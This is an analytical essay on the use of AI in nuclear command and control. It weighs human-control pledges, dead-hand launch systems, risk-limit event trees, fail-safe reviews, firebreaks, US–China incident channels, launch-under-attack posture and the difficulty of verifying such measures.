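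Armed forces want AI mostly for work that comes before the decision to use nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission because they help to interpret vast streams of data. The remark does not show that AI is part of the launch chain, and it may describe mostly routine analysis. But the Lima wording does not cover the use it describes, and Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

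Nuclear war plans, for example, narrow the president's options before the president chooses. Suppose planners use software to reduce 200 possible responses to four. A human still makes the decision, because the president chooses freely among the four. If the software dropped every response that involved waiting, the most important choice, whether to wait, was made before the president saw the options, possibly without anyone noticing.

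The 2022 wording also covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, which should include detecting missiles, assessing the warning and briefing the leader. Read strictly, it would rule out equipment that the three governments already had. NORAD's computers passed warnings on automatically in 1979, and satellites have long detected missile plumes without human help. The governments presumably mean that people supervise such steps and can check the results, but they have not said which actions count as critical or how much supervision is enough. Hawley found a similar gap in the rules for Patriot.

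All these promises also use the word "maintain", so they commit each government to preserve the control it already had. Each government judges for itself what that control was.

### Whether a dead hand would comply

Whether a system like Perimeter would keep the pledge depends on when the human decision must take place. Suppose a leader switches on a fully automatic version in a crisis and then dies in an attack, and sensors trigger the launch. The government could argue that it had kept the Lima pledge because a person had decided in advance that explosions and silence should bring retaliation. On this view, the machine only carried out a conditional order, much as a general does under predelegation.

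The comparison with predelegation is weak because a general with advance permission still decides after the facts are known, and can refuse. The last human judgement about the automatic machine comes before the attack that the machine is meant to answer, and the leader may have been wrong about what the explosions would mean. "Maintain" also suggests control that lasts until the launch. The reading offered by the machine's critics is therefore better, but the text also allows the other one.

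On a plain reading, the two main wordings apply to different arrangements as follows:

| Arrangement | Control over "the decision" (2024) | Control over "informing and executing" (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Software deletes sensor tracks before anyone sees them | Complies | Probably violates it |
| Software recommends a strike and the leader approves | Complies | Depends on how far people control the analysis |
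| A general fires under advance permission | Complies | Complies |
| Bunker officers fire after sensors report explosions and contact is lost | Complies | Depends on whether they can check the sensors |
| A machine fires after a leader has switched it on | Disputed | Almost certainly violates it |

The fourth row matches Hoffman's description of Perimeter, and probably the system the Soviets built. Russia could sign the Lima sentence without changing that system.

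Section 1638 is the clearest of the texts on the last row, though it applies only to the United States. It calls for human action in carrying out the president's decision. An American dead hand like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed would go against that principle even if a president had approved every response beforehand. The section is much more permissive about advice and warning.

### A norm against one machine

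One advantage of the narrow promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, is that China agreed to it. China has not joined the broader Western promise, and when the General Assembly asked for more, no nuclear weapon state voted in favor. A government that held out for rules on sensors, software and planning would probably still be negotiating. The narrow promise is also easy to explain, and an officer or official who opposes an automatic launch system can cite it.

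The pledge does little to weaken the "always" side of the tradeoff, because a state that fears a decapitation strike can still give advance permission to a commander or a submarine crew, as the United States did for decades. Advance permission has its own dangers, but it leaves a person who can object that a warning makes no sense.

The promise would also be hard to break secretly in order to threaten an opponent, because the threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested works only if the opponent hears that a computer will launch the missiles. A leader who had promised human control would have to break that promise openly, and allies and neutral states would notice. The promise offers much less protection against a hidden system built for retaliation, since its owner has no need to mention it.

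Critics reply that governments have renounced something hardly any of them wanted and can now present the problem as solved. Suppose that 10% of the risk of a mistaken launch comes from machines that might fire on their own and 90% from people who might believe a false warning. Perfect compliance with the narrow promise would remove the 10%. But if the promise also made officials less cautious about AI in warning and planning, and the risk from people believing false warnings rose by more than a ninth as a result, the total risk would be higher than before.

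Nobody has shown that this is happening. The 118 governments that voted for the resolution were evidently not reassured, since they took note of the Lima affirmation and asked for more. General Cotton also kept to the narrow promise in his 2024 speech but worried about what it leaves out.

The critics are more persuasive about how people describe the promise. Encode's claim that Section 1638 ensures human authorisation goes beyond what Congress wrote, and Bessent listed among the major achievements of Trump's trip an agreement that neither side had explained. A voter who heard either claim would reasonably conclude that somebody had dealt with AI in nuclear command. The promise is worth keeping as a ban on one kind of machine, and worth extending to Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea if they will accept it. For warning, planning and advice, a government would have to specify which steps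 people must perform, what they must be able to see, and when they may overrule the software. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) similarly argues that security agreements should turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

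## Proposals that go beyond the pledge

A government can keep its pledge of human control and still run a command system that sends its leader false warnings. Critics of the pledge have therefore proposed measures to address the warnings, the software behind them and the pressure to act on them quickly.

### A limit on accidental launches

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose regulating the result rather than the method. Nuclear-armed states would agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and would back this goal with a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

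The idea comes from reactor safety. American regulators at first required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely an accident was. A 1975 government study then estimated the odds by tracing the chains of failures that could release radiation. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device. The Walske criteria for warheads also set a result and leave the means to engineers. Such a rule suits AI because it does not have to change with every new model.

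Saltini and Pan suggest estimating the risk with an event tree, which starts with a failure and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. In their example, an AI system reports a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the mistake, or an operator may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat shapes the options that reach the leader. The table shows such a tree with purely illustrative figures.

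| Step | Chance at this step | How often a false report gets this far | The same, if automation bias makes the human check fail 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false threat | 10 a year | 10 times a year | 10 times a year |
| Automatic checks fail | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| Human check fails | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | Once in a million years | Once in 100,000 years |

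A risk of 1 in a million a year is ten times the proposed limit. Automation bias raises the risk to 100 times the limit, although a human is in the loop in both cases. Saltini and Pan would then require the state to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

Critics can object that the inputs are guesses. Engineers could support the figure for automatic checks with about 3,000 tests without a failure, and commanders could support the figure for human checks with about 300 exercises. But nobody can put a president through hundreds of convincing false warnings, and the same president might react differently in a quiet week than during a war. If the true chance of a launch order is 1 in 10, the final estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

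Multiplying the probabilities of each step also assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose one false report in a million is so realistic that it defeats every safeguard. At ten false reports a year, these reports alone would add a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the total in the original tree. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, so they would keep several layers of backup.

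Experience cannot confirm the result either. A state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. The 66 years without one since a radar mistook the moon for a missile attack show, at the same confidence, only that the chance is below about 1 in 22 a year.

Saltini and Pan reply that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed. States might find that they cannot quantify the risk, or that the lowest risk they can achieve is still unacceptable. Either finding would show the weakness of relying on a promise of human control. Even a risk of 1 in 10 million may be too high for some people. If all nine nuclear-armed states met that limit, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere in the next century would be about 1 in 11,000.

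This is a good reason to do the analysis but a weaker reason to treat the result as a limit, because an official who wanted to approve a system could adjust a guess until the total fell below 1 in 10 million. Event trees are more trustworthy for comparing two designs. If both designs would send their warnings to the same president, a wrong guess about the president changes both totals by the same factor, so the ratio remains correct. Such a comparison would suit the broader goal that AI should not increase the risk.

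The proposed limit also covers only the never requirement, so a force that could not fire at all would meet it. In the example, a state could meet the limit by adding a check that stops nine out of ten false reports. If that check also stopped one real warning in 20, the state would lose the option to launch under attack in 5% of real attacks. A state with submarines at sea could probably accept that, while one that relied on silos might refuse.

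The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* (2025) proposes a domestic alternative with no fixed limit. American defence and nuclear agencies would agree on common tests for AI in the nuclear force, including tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The tests would measure how well human checks work, which is now a guess, and the United States could start them on its own.

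### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and command systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, promotes these reviews. Its fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* describes an American one in the early 1990s. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead it, and the government later adopted improvements her committee identified.

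The United States then went three decades without a similar review, until Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The new reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the group, called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems largely behaved as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test a technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

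A review can serve both sides of the tradeoff. Congress told the reviewers to examine reliability as well as safety and security, so they could look for both a radio link that would fail in a war and software that might raise a false alarm. Outsiders can also draw attention to problems an organisation has failed to fix. A critical report to Congress might have led to NORAD getting the test computer it lacked in November 1979.

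The main advantage is that each state can act without negotiating. But a review cannot force a government to follow its recommendations, and software changes much faster than once in three decades. Reviewers who finished in 2024 could not have examined a model installed in 2026. It would make more sense to repeat the relevant part of the review whenever a command replaces an important model.

Since 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia is not among those countries, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined a 2023 call for all nuclear-weapon states to conduct reviews.

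### Keeping AI out of named functions

A government could ban AI from particular tasks instead of setting a standard for the whole system. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, creating a "firebreak". The paper also recommends that the modernised American command system keep the old system's human checks and leave out unnecessary new software, because complexity creates new ways to fail.

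The gap would stop a faulty warning program from altering launch systems directly, but a person could still believe a false warning. An officer who merely copied a result from one screen to another would pass the error on, so the firebreak would still depend on proper human review. A slow or dead officer would make the always requirement harder to meet, but only a state that planned to launch under attack would lose much from a delay of a minute or two.

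*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since states could otherwise evade it by calling their vehicles conventional. Su and colleagues believe that nobody operates an autonomous nuclear weapon system yet, which makes this a good time for a ban. But Russia would have to accept limits on Poseidon, which it has already spent years developing.

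The Arms Control Association also wants a binding rule that autonomous weapons shut down when they lose radio contact with their controllers. The rule would help ensure that weapons are never used without authorization, but it would make them much less certain to always work when ordered. A state that built a nuclear torpedo to retaliate after losing its leaders would have the most reason to refuse.

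Another kind of exclusion would protect the other side's command system. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two such proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a red line against AI attacking nuclear command systems by itself. A state that fears for its command system may delegate or automate launch, as some teams did in Schneider and colleagues' war games. A red line that reassured China could therefore also protect the United States from a mistaken Chinese launch. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

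Banning AI from the whole nuclear force would be a mistake if AI could do some jobs safely. Lin suggests using it to help screen people who work with nuclear weapons, by flagging warning signs such as financial trouble or criminal conduct for a human reviewer. It might also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. Both uses would serve the never requirement, but they could harm the always requirement if false flags kept too many reliable people from their posts. The reviewer would therefore need time to clear those people.

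The European Leadership Network's 2026 *Firebreaks* project, with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners, aims to turn such ideas into a menu of specific policies. *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to test the policies in tabletop exercises set in the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. A rule that suits a country with several independent sensors may not suit one with a single kind of sensor.

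### Confidence-building measures and incident channels

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrict either country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification.

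Governments can choose how far to go. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, sort possible measures into four groups:

- limits on AI in certain weapons and command systems;
- shared standards for safe and responsible use;
- better communication in a crisis;
- education and exchanges between governments and industry.

They also rank the options in each group by effort. For limits on AI, the easiest option is a public statement, such as General Shanahan's rejection of an American dead hand. The hardest is an agreement among several nuclear-armed states.

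The new incident channel still needs rules. Each government gave it only one sentence in the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as a deliberate attack.

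Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such a line would work in time. According to AsiaOne, she points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She expects Chinese officials to stay silent until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A delay of days might be acceptable when explaining a program that has turned up on the wrong network, but a missile arrives within half an hour, so both countries would have to let duty officers send certain messages, agreed in advance, as soon as a missile warning came in.

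Even a prompt message may be false. A country that had launched a real attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident, and a rival that believed this could lose its silos. The message is therefore most useful to a state that could wait and still retaliate after an attack, because it can hold its fire without trusting the sender.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange on technical risks, without negotiations over export controls or access to models. They want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Such talks could at least help each side recognise the other's accidents.

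Su and colleagues also suggest rules for military conduct, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The rules would cover provocative uses of AI, such as Australian, British and US tests of software that helps to track Chinese submarines. With such restraint, the three countries would give up an advantage in a war, but China would have less reason to fear for its submarines and less reason to launch its other missiles on a doubtful warning.

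### More time to decide

Participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues thought AI in nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* predicts that AI-enabled warfare will instead leave less time for human judgement. Software can save minutes at best, but a change in launch posture could give leaders hours. A state could drop its plans to launch under attack, make its missiles physically slower to fire, or scrap the silo-based missiles that create the pressure to launch quickly.

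If a leader who plans to wait for explosions had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ordering a launch on a false report, instead of 1 in 100, the yearly risk in the earlier event tree would fall to 1 in 100 million. That is a tenth of Saltini and Pan's limit, without any improvement in sensors or software. Even with automation bias, the risk would only just reach the limit.

The main objection to giving up launch under attack is that it would weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knows that missiles will stay in their silos until warheads land can plan to destroy them there. How much this matters depends on the country's other forces. If a country had 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and 800 warheads on submarines at sea, an attacker who destroyed every silo would face 800 warheads instead of 1,200, which is still a strong deterrent. A country with 100 missiles in silos and no submarines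 could lose nearly its whole nuclear force. The objection is therefore weak for the United States but strong for a state with a small, exposed force.

A state could reduce this disadvantage by dropping the plan while keeping the physical ability to launch quickly. An attacker could never be sure that the leader would wait, but the leader might still launch in a panic. Making the missiles slower to fire would remove the temptation to do so, but both sides might rush to return them to readiness in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Scrapping the silo-based missiles would avoid this rush but permanently give up whatever deterrence they provide.

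Waiting also requires a command system that can survive the first explosions, as Odom argued after the false alarms of 1980.

Current trends make such changes less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Su and colleagues warn that states may adopt a launch-on-warning posture if they fear losing their second-strike capability. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* argues that AI and drone swarms may soon make mobile missile launchers easier to find, and that states that own them may respond by putting more warheads on missiles they can launch on warning.

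### Verification and self-imposed limits

Past arms control agreements dealt largely with things that others could see, such as the construction of submarines and missile silos, which satellites could detect. Lin points out that AI development takes place indoors, and that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code. Even then, a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command.

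A government could also cheat easily by showing inspectors an approved program while running a different one elsewhere, or by changing the approved program an hour after they left. Effective inspections would also require access to NC3, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret because a rival that learned how the system worked might learn how to disable it. Inspections meant to protect the never requirement could therefore weaken the always requirement.

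Participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues suggested technical solutions, including zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a program has some property without revealing the program. Such a proof could show that a program met a standard, but inspectors would still have to establish that the command post was running that program and nothing else. Participants also suggested tracking purchases of computing power. That might reveal a very large AI project, but it could miss a small program for sorting warnings, which could run on ordinary machines.

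The proposals differ in how much a rival could check:

| Proposal | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The published method | Whether the estimates are honest |
| Fail-safe review | That the review took place | Secret findings and most repairs |
| AI kept out of a function | The official policy | The software in use |
| Incident channel | Whether anyone answers | Whether the message is true |
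| No launch under attack | Stated doctrine and some exercises | What the leader would order |
| Scrapping silo-based missiles | Demolished silos | Any missiles kept elsewhere |

Saltini and Pan prefer broad safety goals partly because specific rules for AI would be hard to verify. But their numerical limit would be even harder to verify, because a rival could check the estimate only by examining the entire command system.

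Lin responds that a state cannot stop a rival from using AI to hunt its submarines unless the rival agrees, and that without verification it has little reason to trust such an agreement. But a state can reduce the danger from AI in its own nuclear force on its own. If the United States keeps an unreliable program out of its warning system, it lowers the chance of a mistaken American launch, whatever China does. Lin therefore recommends that each state limit its own use of AI in nuclear forces, following his six conditions for lower-risk uses.

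States may accept such limits out of self-interest even if they reject international promises. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said that AI was not yet understood well enough even for some routine work, and that nuclear weapons needed "constant human attention".

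That reasoning could change as AI improves, and a government that sets its own limits can drop them in secret. Self-restraint also works best where the software would have made the force less dependable anyway. It is much harder to keep up if a program would help missiles survive an attack, because the state would then be less sure of meeting the always requirement, while its rival may not hold back. However careful the United States is, a mistaken Russian launch could destroy it, so it has reason to help Russia avoid false alarms even when it cannot check how Russia uses the help.
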